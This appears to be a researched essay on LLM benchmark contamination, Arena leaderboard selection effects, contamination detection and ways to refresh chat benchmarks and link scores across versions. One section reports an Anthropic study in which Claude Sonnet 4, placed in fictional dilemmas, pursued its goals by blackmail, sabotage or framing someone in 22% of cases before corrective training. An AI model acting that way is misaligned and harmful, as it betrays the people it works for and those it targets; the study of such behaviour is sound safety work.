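*The Leaderboard Illusion* directly tests the effect of training on data like the benchmark's own. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, a company with models on Arena. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena conversations. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. The runs were otherwise identical. Each used about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128), and the researchers did not tune the settings.

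They compared each model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 500 Arena-Hard-Auto prompts, using a November 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested all three on MMLU. The third column below shows each win rate as a gap on Arena's rating scale.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Gap to Llama in Arena points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
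| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and three-quarters of the 204-point rise came with the first 30% of Arena data. Sampling error does not plausibly explain these gains, because even the smaller increase, from 42.7% to 49.9%, exceeds the 6.2 points needed for a statistically significant difference between two independent sets of 500 results.

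### Overfitting, or learning what users want

*The Leaderboard Illusion* interprets the result as a sign of overfitting, because the gains on Arena-Hard-Auto did not carry over to MMLU. But MMLU is a poor test of overfitting here, because a model can become much more useful to people without scoring much higher on it, as Vicuna did compared with LLaMA. The MMLU scores also don't fall steadily as the share of Arena data grows. The model trained with 70% Arena data lost only 0.6 points, which could be chance even on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions.

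On a more favourable interpretation, Arena conversations are real requests, so a model that trains on them gets better at answering people. Arena's operators take this view of the site's data in general. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they said it was positive if the data helped models "optimize for millions of people's preferences".

Leaked test items are another possible explanation, since the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts came from Arena. The paper calls them held out but doesn't describe any check for copies in the training data. For leaks alone to explain the whole gain in win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%, more than a third of the 500 prompts would have to have leaked, even if the model won on every leaked prompt. The judge's preferences may also have contributed if the training conversations included answers from GPT-4o.

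The published results fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two, and deciding between them would take a better control. The researchers could remove near copies of the test prompts from all the training data, then train a fourth model on the same number of real conversations from another source, such as WildChat. They could then test all four models on requests from a third source, with people as judges. If the 70% model gained about 26 points there too, it would have learned something users want in general. If it gained only three points, nearly nine-tenths of its improvement would be specific to the benchmark. If the WildChat model did just as well on Arena-Hard-Auto, the benefit would come from real conversations of any kind, not Arena's in particular.

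The operators also objected to the experiment itself. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 items with an LLM judge and no human votes, so a 112% gain on it does not mean a 112% gain on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* relies on the 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but this was measured on existing models and need not hold for a model fitted to one of the rankings. The result is still relevant to fixed chat benchmarks, which are what the experiment tested.

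### A case with a separate audit

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on safety rather than helpfulness, with the kind of outside check that the Arena study lacked. The researchers used a test that puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained the model on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well.

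Training on about 10,000 such transcripts reduced the rate to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. No test item had leaked, and the company had finished the model's initial training before it published the test. The model did not improve on separate automated audits of its behaviour, though a reader who saw only the test results would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

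The researchers then tried quite different training data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on these conversations matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The type of training data affected how much of the improvement carried over, which could not be seen from the test score alone.

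Training on Arena-style requests could likewise make a model more helpful by teaching it to work out what a person needs, or it could only teach the model to produce the length and layout that win votes on Arena. Either would raise the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto.

### How often Arena's prompts repeat

Arena receives new prompts every day, which should make it harder to fit a model to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. Counting close matches as well (cosine similarity above 0.95) raised the share to 9%. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Arena's published datasets don't show these repeats because the operators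 remove duplicates first.

Memorising repeated prompts gives a developer a modest advantage. If 9% of next month's prompts match ones she already has, and her model wins 80% of those instead of 50%, its overall win rate rises from 50% to 52.7%, which adds about 19 Arena points. That gain would matter at the top of the ranking, where models can be two points apart. But the advantage is probably smaller, because many repeated prompts are likely to be greetings and other short messages on which good models hardly differ. A benchmark that filters for difficulty and removes duplicates would drop most of these prompts.

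Recent prompts also help predict what people will ask next, and companies have very unequal access to them. A company that serves its own model through an API sees every prompt Arena sends to that model, while a company whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena data by April 2025, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% combined. Testing more models also brings in more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

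The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still provide for sharing conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. The site therefore supplies some of the data companies could use to fit their models to it.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 such variants from Meta on the main leaderboard leading up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025. When a company publishes only its best result, that result reflects luck as well as the model's quality.

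To measure the luck, Cohere submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice in March 2025 without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Cohere also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so their scores differ by no more than the expected noise. This is consistent with the figures, since each score has a margin of about 21 points and the 17-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors. But a company that can pick the higher of two scores for the same model still gains about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference even though their intervals also overlap.

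The expected gain from luck when a company picks the best of N identical variants is

m × 347 / √n

where n is the number of votes for each variant, 347/√n is the standard error of a score, and m is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m is 0.56 for two variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. With 3,000 votes each, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses an approximation, m = √(2 ln N), which gives 18 points, and LMArena's own simulation gave about 11. The two sides therefore differ little about identical models.

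The researchers' larger disagreement with the operators is about variants that differ in quality. In a simulation in an early version of the paper, private testing raised the best score by 100 points. The operators objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed, and that it mixed luck with real differences in quality. They also argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help a company find its best model. The revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still mentions 100 points for ten.

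The two parts of the gain can be separated. Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds a standard error of 6.3. The best observed score will be about 47 points above the average variant. The share of this that is real is

20² / (20² + 6.3²) = 91%

or about 43 points, which leaves 4 points of luck. The operators are right that luck is a small part of the total under these assumptions.

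A variant's high score on Arena shows only that the site's visitors prefer it. A company that tries many styles and keeps the most popular one is fitting its model to Arena's voters, even if it never trains on their votes. Llama 4 shows how much such a variant can differ from the public product. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, was customised for human preference. They then added the publicly released version separately. Arena's current rules require a company that gets a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

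New votes remove the luck from a model's score but not the model's fit to Arena's voters. Arena now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes stay in the calculation, a 14-point bias from 3,000 votes falls to about 8 or 9 points after 2,000 new ones. A score based only on the new votes would have no such bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant and limit how many each company can test at once, for example to three. The April 2026 rules still allow a company to test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any of them.

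On a fixed benchmark, developers can make the same selection privately, so nobody else can count the attempts. Suppose 20 versions of a model each have a true win rate of 50% and are tested on 500 queries. If their results are independent, the best version's score will be about 4 points too high on average. If their results on the same queries have a correlation of 0.6, it will be about 2.6 points too high. New votes can't correct this because the queries stay the same. To avoid this bias, the developer would have to choose a version on one set of queries and report its score on another.

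### Detecting contamination

Someone with access to the training data can search it for the benchmark's queries. Exact copies are easy to find, but a search for matching words will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Outsiders rarely have this access, so many detection methods examine the model instead. They typically check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the text of a test item or to its own answer.

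The usual measure of a contamination detector is AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen item from the training data a higher score than an unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B version of Qwen 2.5 on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, with worked solutions. Its average score was 8.8 points higher than after similar training without the test questions. Several detectors then reached an AUROC of about 73%, and one that assumed access to the distribution of the training data reached 89%.

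Detectors with these scores would still miss many leaked queries and flag some clean ones. Suppose that 50 of 500 queries have leaked, that a detector's scores for leaked and clean queries follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the maintainers accept false alarms on 5% of clean queries. The detector would flag about 22 clean queries, along with about 11 leaked ones if its AUROC is 73%, or 27 if it is 89%. Either result would justify a closer look but would not show which queries to remove.

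Wang and colleagues also found that in other realistic settings, most detection methods did little better than guessing, even though the scores remained inflated. Detectors also perform poorly on questions used in a model's reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers instead of training it to copy them. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports average AUROCs of 44–51% for three standard detectors, though its own method did better. This failure may matter less than it seems, because in Wang and colleagues' experiments, including the test questions in a short run of reinforcement learning did not significantly change the scores.

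All these tests used questions with right answers. A chat query can have more than one good answer, so a detector that checks only one may miss a model that trained on another.

Maintainers can check for contamination more directly by comparing a suspect model's win rate on the old queries with its win rate on new ones from the same source. The new queries may be harder, so maintainers should also test models that are too old to have been trained on either set. If the suspect model drops from 60% to 51% and the older models drop from 50% to 49%, the excess drop is eight points. With 500 queries in each set, chance alone could lower the suspect model's win rate by up to about six points, so this method can detect only substantial contamination. It also can't detect distribution overfitting, because a model fitted to the source will do well on the new queries too.

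A search for leaked items also can't detect whether a model has learned the judge's preferences. The maintainers can check for this by rescoring the same answers with a judge from another company. A large change in the ranking would suggest that some models have been fitted to the original judge.

### What withholding the queries prevents

Keeping the queries private prevents them from entering training data through the web, which is how accidental contamination usually happens. It protects less well against the developers of the models being tested. To test a model through its developer's API, the maintainers have to send it every query, and the developer could keep a copy. The maintainers can ask the developer to promise not to train on the queries, but they can't easily check that the promise is kept. They can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by running it on their own computers.

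Checklists and reference answers are easier to protect than queries, because only the judge has to receive them. But if the judge is a commercial model, its provider receives the queries, the checklists and its competitors' answers.

Keeping the test queries secret does little to prevent training on the same distribution. A developer who knows that the private queries came from WildChat can train on the rest of WildChat. If she knows which model is the judge, she can train on that model's answers. She can also use the scores that the maintainers return to choose among variants of her model, without seeing any queries. The maintainers can make this selection harder by limiting the number of submissions and publishing every result.

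Evidence on whether keeping queries private helps in practice is limited. Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit, but they studied only four private benchmarks. Maintainers who keep their queries private can still let outsiders look for faulty items by publishing a random sample and dropping those queries from the score.

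## Automatic updating and comparable scores

Replacing a benchmark's queries makes leaked copies of the old ones useless, but it also means that new scores are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. If a model wins 60% of comparisons on last year's queries and its successor wins 55% on this year's, the successor may be worse or the new queries may be harder. The update procedure therefore has to produce a similar test each time, and the maintainers need a way to relate the new scores to the old ones.

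### Repeating a score and repeating a test

A benchmark can be reproducible in the sense that the same items give the same scores, or in the sense that the same procedure, run on new data, gives an equivalent test, with a similar mix and difficulty of queries and the same ranking of models. MT-Bench is reproducible only in the first sense. Anyone with access to its judge can rerun the 80 tasks, but people wrote them by hand, so there is no procedure for generating another 80 like them.

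A benchmark can give consistent rankings even if its past results can't be checked. For example, a company might draw 500 new queries from its traffic every Monday, have the newest available model judge the answers, and delete everything on Sunday. The rankings might agree closely from week to week, but nobody could check last month's because the queries and answers would be gone.

Even when the items stay the same, scores may vary between runs. Arena had GPT-4 Turbo repeat its judgements of one model three times and found slight differences, although the setting that controls randomness was at zero. If the judge is a commercial model and its provider withdraws it, nobody can reproduce the scores. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because the maintainers can keep a copy.

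### New queries from live logs

The most direct way to update a benchmark for open-ended chat is to run the same selection procedure on a newer log. Li and colleagues present BenchBuilder as a way to do this continuously without human involvement. LMSYS (2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto in April and listed its freshness as "Frequent Updates".

Only one new version of Arena-Hard seems to have followed. The file history of LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer* dates the release of v2.0 to spring 2025. A year later, the page for LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* still dated the dataset's last change to May 1, 2025. Arena's *Product Changelog* mentions no newer version through late October 2026, though it mainly covers the website.

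The new version has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, and its judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. A third of the test is now creative writing, whereas the first version was mostly technical. This improves coverage, but a model's scores on the two versions can differ because of changes in the queries, the mix of query types or the judge.

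WildBench, which draws on WildChat, moved from V1 to V2 in the same way. A third version would be short of fresh queries, because the largest public release of WildChat ends in July 2025. Developers have had more than a year to train on even its newest queries.

Arena has the live traffic that such updates need. Since July 30, 2026, it has used that traffic in AutoEval, a service that scores new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena samples a real prompt and one model's answer from the site, then has the new model answer the same prompt. A reward model trained on millions of votes predicts which of the two answers people would prefer, and this prediction takes the place of a human vote.

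To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released later. The ranking correlation between these scores and the models' live scores was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 Arena points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-rated one over 90% of the time. This is good evidence that automatic scoring can stay accurate on new, open-ended queries when the aim is to predict votes. However, outsiders can't reproduce a score without the sampled prompts and the reward model.

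### Dated sources and answers that refresh

Other benchmarks build questions from material too recent for models to have trained on. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) uses recent competitions, news articles, film synopses and datasets. Its creators planned to replace a sixth of the questions each month, renewing the whole test about every six months. They would publish new questions after a one-month delay and retire the oldest and easiest tasks first.

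The paper lists two completed updates. The first added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132, fewer than a sixth of the total (about 167). The paper's results include a model from November 20, 2024, five months after the June 24 release that the documentation for Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* gives as an example. This suggests that the monthly schedule had already slipped.

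LiveBench includes only questions whose answers a program can check, which limits its use of ordinary chat queries. One task gives the model a recent *Guardian* article and asks for a summary that follows instructions such as a word limit. The program checks whether the summary follows the instructions, but not whether it is good. A chat benchmark could use the same articles, but it would need a judge to assess the writing.

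*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to update the test without human labour. The program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates, for facts that changed after a model's training data ended. One example is Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The program finds a Wikipedia article revised after the change, checks that its summary mentions both the player and the new club, and fills in a question template. For each update, the maintainers download the latest copy of Wikidata and run the program again. Human checkers found that over 96% of the answers and supporting articles were accurate.

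This method gives a strong guarantee against leaks, but it has to be repeated for every model with more recent training data. Wu and colleagues also use only factual questions because, they argue, it is hard to establish which knowledge a summarization or programming task relies on and to write good new tasks of these kinds automatically. They add that two earlier benchmarks that depended on human labour, RealTimeQA and KoLA, had "barely been updated recently".

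A benchmark can also keep its questions and let the answers change. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial benchmark that stores each question, such as what a share's closing price was on the latest trading day, with a short program. Every day the program fetches the correct answer from a professional data service, and the maintainers save a dated copy. Models can be compared only if they are given the same questions and graded against the same day's answers.

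Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers changed. Copying the previous day's answers failed on 66 questions the first time and 68 the second, so a leaked answer sheet would be wrong on most questions within a day. Because the questions stayed the same, Wang and colleagues could also see changes that didn't show in the totals. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 of 85 questions right on both September 14 and 16, but it had gone from right to wrong on 11 questions and from wrong to right on 11 others.

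Anyone can use the dated answers to regrade old replies, but the test can't be fully reproduced later, because a model that searches the web next month for the "latest" price will find different pages. Only users of the proprietary data service can update the answers. The method is also of little use for most chat queries, such as a request to write an email to a landlord, because no program can look up the correct answer.

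### Rewriting old items

Rewriting an old item is meant to make memorised answers less useful while still testing the same thing. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 rewriting methods on five benchmarks. The study took ten models that had passed three contamination checks and trained copies of them on the original test questions.

They measured the fidelity and resistance of each kind of rewrite. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model's result, right or wrong, stays the same after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model's result stays the same after it has trained on the originals. With no rewriting, fidelity is 1 by definition. The table gives some of the MMLU results after the heavier of two doses of contamination.

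| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Six kinds of edit combined | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New questions in a similar style | 0.696 | 0.893 |
| New questions analysing the same concepts | 0.666 | 0.964 |

Light edits preserved the test but hardly reduced the effect of contamination, while heavier edits could change a question's meaning. For example, one edit limited "At what age can you vote?" to the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

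Sun and colleagues correctly conclude that no strategy significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks, but the four strategies that wrote new questions improved it on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them. The low fidelity of those new questions is a serious problem only if each one must replace a particular old one. A model that gets 70% right on each of two unrelated sets of questions will have matching results on about 58% of the pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), so a fidelity of 0.67 is not far above what unrelated questions would give. An updated benchmark can still be equivalent as a whole if it has the same mix of questions and difficulty and ranks models the same way, which fidelity doesn't measure.

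Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ArenaBencher*, combined rewriting with selection by failure. For each item, their program works as follows:

1. GPT-4o describes the ability that the item tests.
2. It writes five new versions with answers.
3. It checks that each answer is correct and that the version still tests the same ability.
4. Three models, sampled from a pool of six, attempt the versions that pass.
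5. The program keeps up to three versions on which those models do worst, and shows them to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.

After three rounds, the hardest remaining version replaces the original. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the best model's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 58.6%. Three experts checked 100 of the new items and judged that 95 kept the original aim and 96 were correct. One faulty item had no solution because it required comparing two speeds but left out the time needed to do so.

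The update made the tests harder but brought the models' scores closer together, although the paper's abstract reports better separability. The average distance between a model's score and the mean fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K, and it also fell on the tests of common sense and safety.

Rewriting could work for open-ended requests if a judge assessed the answers, but without a reference answer it would be harder to check that a new version is equivalent to the original. Rewriting also can't improve coverage, because a rewritten set of queries from 2024 still reflects what people asked in 2024.

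### Do regenerated tests rank models alike?

A maintainer can test the second kind of reproducibility by running the whole procedure several times and comparing the rankings. Deniz and colleagues ran it three times for each part of SSP-Bench, whose items test safety and related behaviour. Their stability score is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the Kendall correlation between two rankings. If there are no ties, this is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order.

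Stability was 0.97 for safety, 0.93 for needless refusals and 0.87 for hallucination, meaning that about 3% of model pairs changed order between runs on safety and 13% on hallucination. In the main results, the hallucination scores of all but the weakest model were within about seven points of each other, which makes reversals more likely. Stability was 0.98 for privacy, but the three privacy versions only filled the same templates with different invented details, which is an easier test of the procedure.

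A procedure can produce consistent rankings that still differ from those of the test it is meant to replace. The new safety ranking had almost no correlation with that of an older, fixed set of tests (τ = −0.02). Deniz and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the old set, which averaged tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with tests of whether its output contains harmful language. When they used only the refusal tests from the old set, the correlation rose to 0.67. Checking only the stability of the new test would not have revealed this change in what was measured.

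They also replaced the small open models that guide the writing of new items with three stronger commercial ones. The resulting safety rankings had a correlation of 0.93, about the same as between ordinary reruns, so changing the panel made no visible difference. On this test, changing the safety judge had a somewhat larger effect than changing the panel or using a completely new set of prompts. Two judges scoring the same answers produced rankings with a correlation of 0.86, although no model moved more than two places.

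### Drift in the log and the annotator

The steering experiment doesn't show whether a procedure like BenchBuilder will select the same kind of query when its annotator, the model that labels prompts, is replaced. A strict threshold makes the selection sensitive to small changes in labeling. Suppose that 180 of 1,000 prompts meet at least six of the criteria and 200 meet exactly five. If a new annotator credits a quarter of those 200 with one more criterion, 50 more prompts qualify and make up 22% of the new pool, even though the users haven't changed. If the extra criterion is usually creativity, the mix of prompts will shift too.

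Such drift can be hard to interpret. In 2024, roughly 20% of Arena's prompts qualified as hard. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the share was about a third by November 2025. It also introduced a stricter "Expert" category, which accepts 5.5% of prompts. People may have started asking harder questions, or the labelling may have become less strict. To find out, the maintainers could relabel a sample of the 2024 prompts with the current annotator. If a third of those now qualified, the change in labelling would explain the rise.

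Li and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 3 70B on the same log is the closest published test of changing the annotator. The result is reassuring about separability, but it doesn't show whether the two annotators chose the same mix of tasks. Before switching, maintainers should have both annotators select a test from the same log, then compare the categories and the rankings.

The log also changes when its website does. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* attributes shifts in ratings partly to users' changing preferences and partly to a new interface. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the leaderboard would count votes from the tenth of ordinary one-model chats that Arena had been turning into comparisons between two models. These comparisons brought longer and harder queries and more coding. They also introduced biases towards the answer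 on the left and towards models from the company that had supplied the earlier turns. Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry formula to correct for both biases, but the corrections don't restore the old mix of queries. A benchmark drawn from the log after May could therefore differ from an earlier one even with the same annotator and rules.

### Linking scores through anchor models

Maintainers can estimate how much harder or easier a new version is by running the same models, called anchor models, on both versions. They can then use the change in the anchors' scores to convert other models' new scores to the old scale. This conversion usually works better in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), than in percentage points. If the anchors scored 11 points lower on the new version, for example, adding 11 points to a new score of 92% would give 103%.

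Suppose that two anchors have these scores:

| Model | Old set | New set | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 70% | 60% | 0.44 |
| Anchor B | 50% | 38% | 0.49 |

On average, log-odds are 0.47 higher on the old set than on the new one. A new model that scores 55% on the new set has log-odds of 0.20. Adding 0.47 gives 0.67, which corresponds to about 66% on the old set.

This estimate is too high if items from the old set had leaked to an anchor. Suppose leaked items raised anchor B's old score from a true 44% to 50%. With the true score, B's difference in log-odds would be 0.25, the average difference would be 0.35, and the new model's equivalent score would be about 63%. The two anchors' differences would also agree less closely than they do with the inflated score, so close agreement between two anchors doesn't prove that either is unaffected by leaks.

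ArenaBencher's published GSM8K results show how much the choice of anchor can matter. The log-odds of a correct answer were lower on the rewritten test by between 1.7 and 2.1 for five of the six models, but by only 0.5 for Mistral 7B. A new model's score of 50% on the rewritten test would convert to about 63% on the original if Mistral were the only anchor, and to about 86% if the other five were the anchors. Mistral may have gained less than the others from earlier exposure to GSM8K, or the new problems may suit it better. The maintainers shouldn't publish a single conversion, because none works for all six models.

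Linking also adds noise. With 500 queries in each set and independent errors, the 95% interval around the estimate of 66% runs from about 60% to 71%. Ten similar anchors would narrow it only to about 62–70%, because the new model's own score is also uncertain. Errors build up if maintainers link each version only to the one before. A link through two anchors has a standard error of about 2 points at this level, so a chain of four such links has a standard error of about 4 points.

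Good anchor models span the range of scores and come from several developers. Models trained before the old set was published can't have learned its items, but they may be too weak to show how the change affects the strongest models. Maintainers also need some newer anchors and should check whether the two groups give different score conversions.

### Linking scores through shared items

Another way to link versions is to keep some items. If 100 of the old 500 queries stay in the new set, evaluators can compare a new model's results on them directly with the stored results of older models, including models that no longer exist. Both sets of results must use the same judge and baseline. With 100 queries, the margin of error is almost 10 points each way for a model scoring near 50%.

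Developers have had longer to train on the shared items than on the new queries, so maintainers should check whether a new model's lead over an old anchor is much larger on the shared items. LiveBench's planned turnover would keep five-sixths of the questions from one version to the next, but if the oldest questions were always replaced first, versions six months apart would share almost no questions.

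### Changing the judge or the baseline

A new judge can change the scores even if the queries and answers stay the same. When Arena replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge for the first version of Arena-Hard-Auto, scores for Claude models generally rose. The new judge also less often called one answer significantly better than another, and it overlooked small errors in coding and mathematics that GPT-4 Turbo had penalised heavily. In one experiment, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to answer in as much detail as possible, Claude 3 Opus gave it a win rate of over 40% against GPT-4. The two judges' verdicts were within one grade of each other 80% of the time.

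Maintainers can measure the effect of a new judge by having it assess the stored answers to the old queries before they change anything else. Suppose a model's score falls from 60% to 54% with the new judge and then to 48% on the new queries. Half of the 12-point fall comes from the judge, which the maintainers could not have known if they had changed the judge and the queries at the same time.

They will also have to replace the baseline once strong models beat it on nearly every query. The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly convert old win rates to new ones. If the new baseline beats the old one 75% of the time, a model that won 80% of comparisons with the old baseline should win about 57% with the new one. It is safer to have the judge compare the tested models' stored answers with the new baseline's, which requires new judgements but no new answers from those models.

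Changes to the definition of a score should be handled the same way. In October 2026, Arena began using an LLM judge instead of fixed rules to detect errors when measuring agents' use of the command line. It renamed the measure from "Bash Recovery" to "Bash Reliability", explained why many models had moved, and said it would publish recalculated past scores. The new name makes it harder to mistake the new scores for a continuation of the old ones.

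### Frozen releases, reruns and retirement

Reproducing an old score requires each release to have a date and a complete record, including the queries, checklists, judge version and instructions, baseline answers, tested models' answers and verdicts. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, lets users choose a LiveBench release by date, but warns that later changes to the dataset might break its code. LiveSearch stops with an error if a dated answer is missing, rather than silently using an older one.

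A record of individual verdicts is more useful than a table of final scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* gives the results of 72 models on each of the first version's 500 queries. Maintainers could use any of these models as an anchor by running it on a new version, as long as it is still available and the judging is comparable. Commercial models often aren't available for long, so some anchors should have open weights. Maintainers should record the dated version of each commercial model, since a provider may change the model behind a general name.

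Rerunning every current model on the new test removes the need to link scores within a ranking. White and colleagues planned to do this for LiveBench by keeping at most 50 models and testing them on about 200 questions a month. At Arena-Hard-Auto's price of about $20 per model, running 50 models on a new set of 500 queries would cost about $1,000. Replacing only a sixth of the queries would cut this to less than $200 if the judge and baseline stayed the same. Withdrawn models can't be rerun, so they should stay in the old ranking or appear in the new one with an estimated score and a wide interval.

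Maintainers should decide in advance when to retire a version. Otherwise they may be tempted to retire it when the ranking is inconvenient, or to keep a popular test after it has stopped working. They could set a maximum age and retire a version early if paired comparisons no longer separate the top models, or if the scores of suspect models fall much more than those of clean anchors on new queries. LiveBench's rule of replacing the easiest tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also changes what the test measures. For a chat benchmark, the replacements should come from the same categories, or each update will remove more of the ordinary requests that models handle well.

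The old and new versions of the benchmark should overlap for a while. If the maintainers run each new model on both for two or three months, they can use those models as anchors for comparing scores across versions, and they can see any disagreement between the rankings before they retire the old version.
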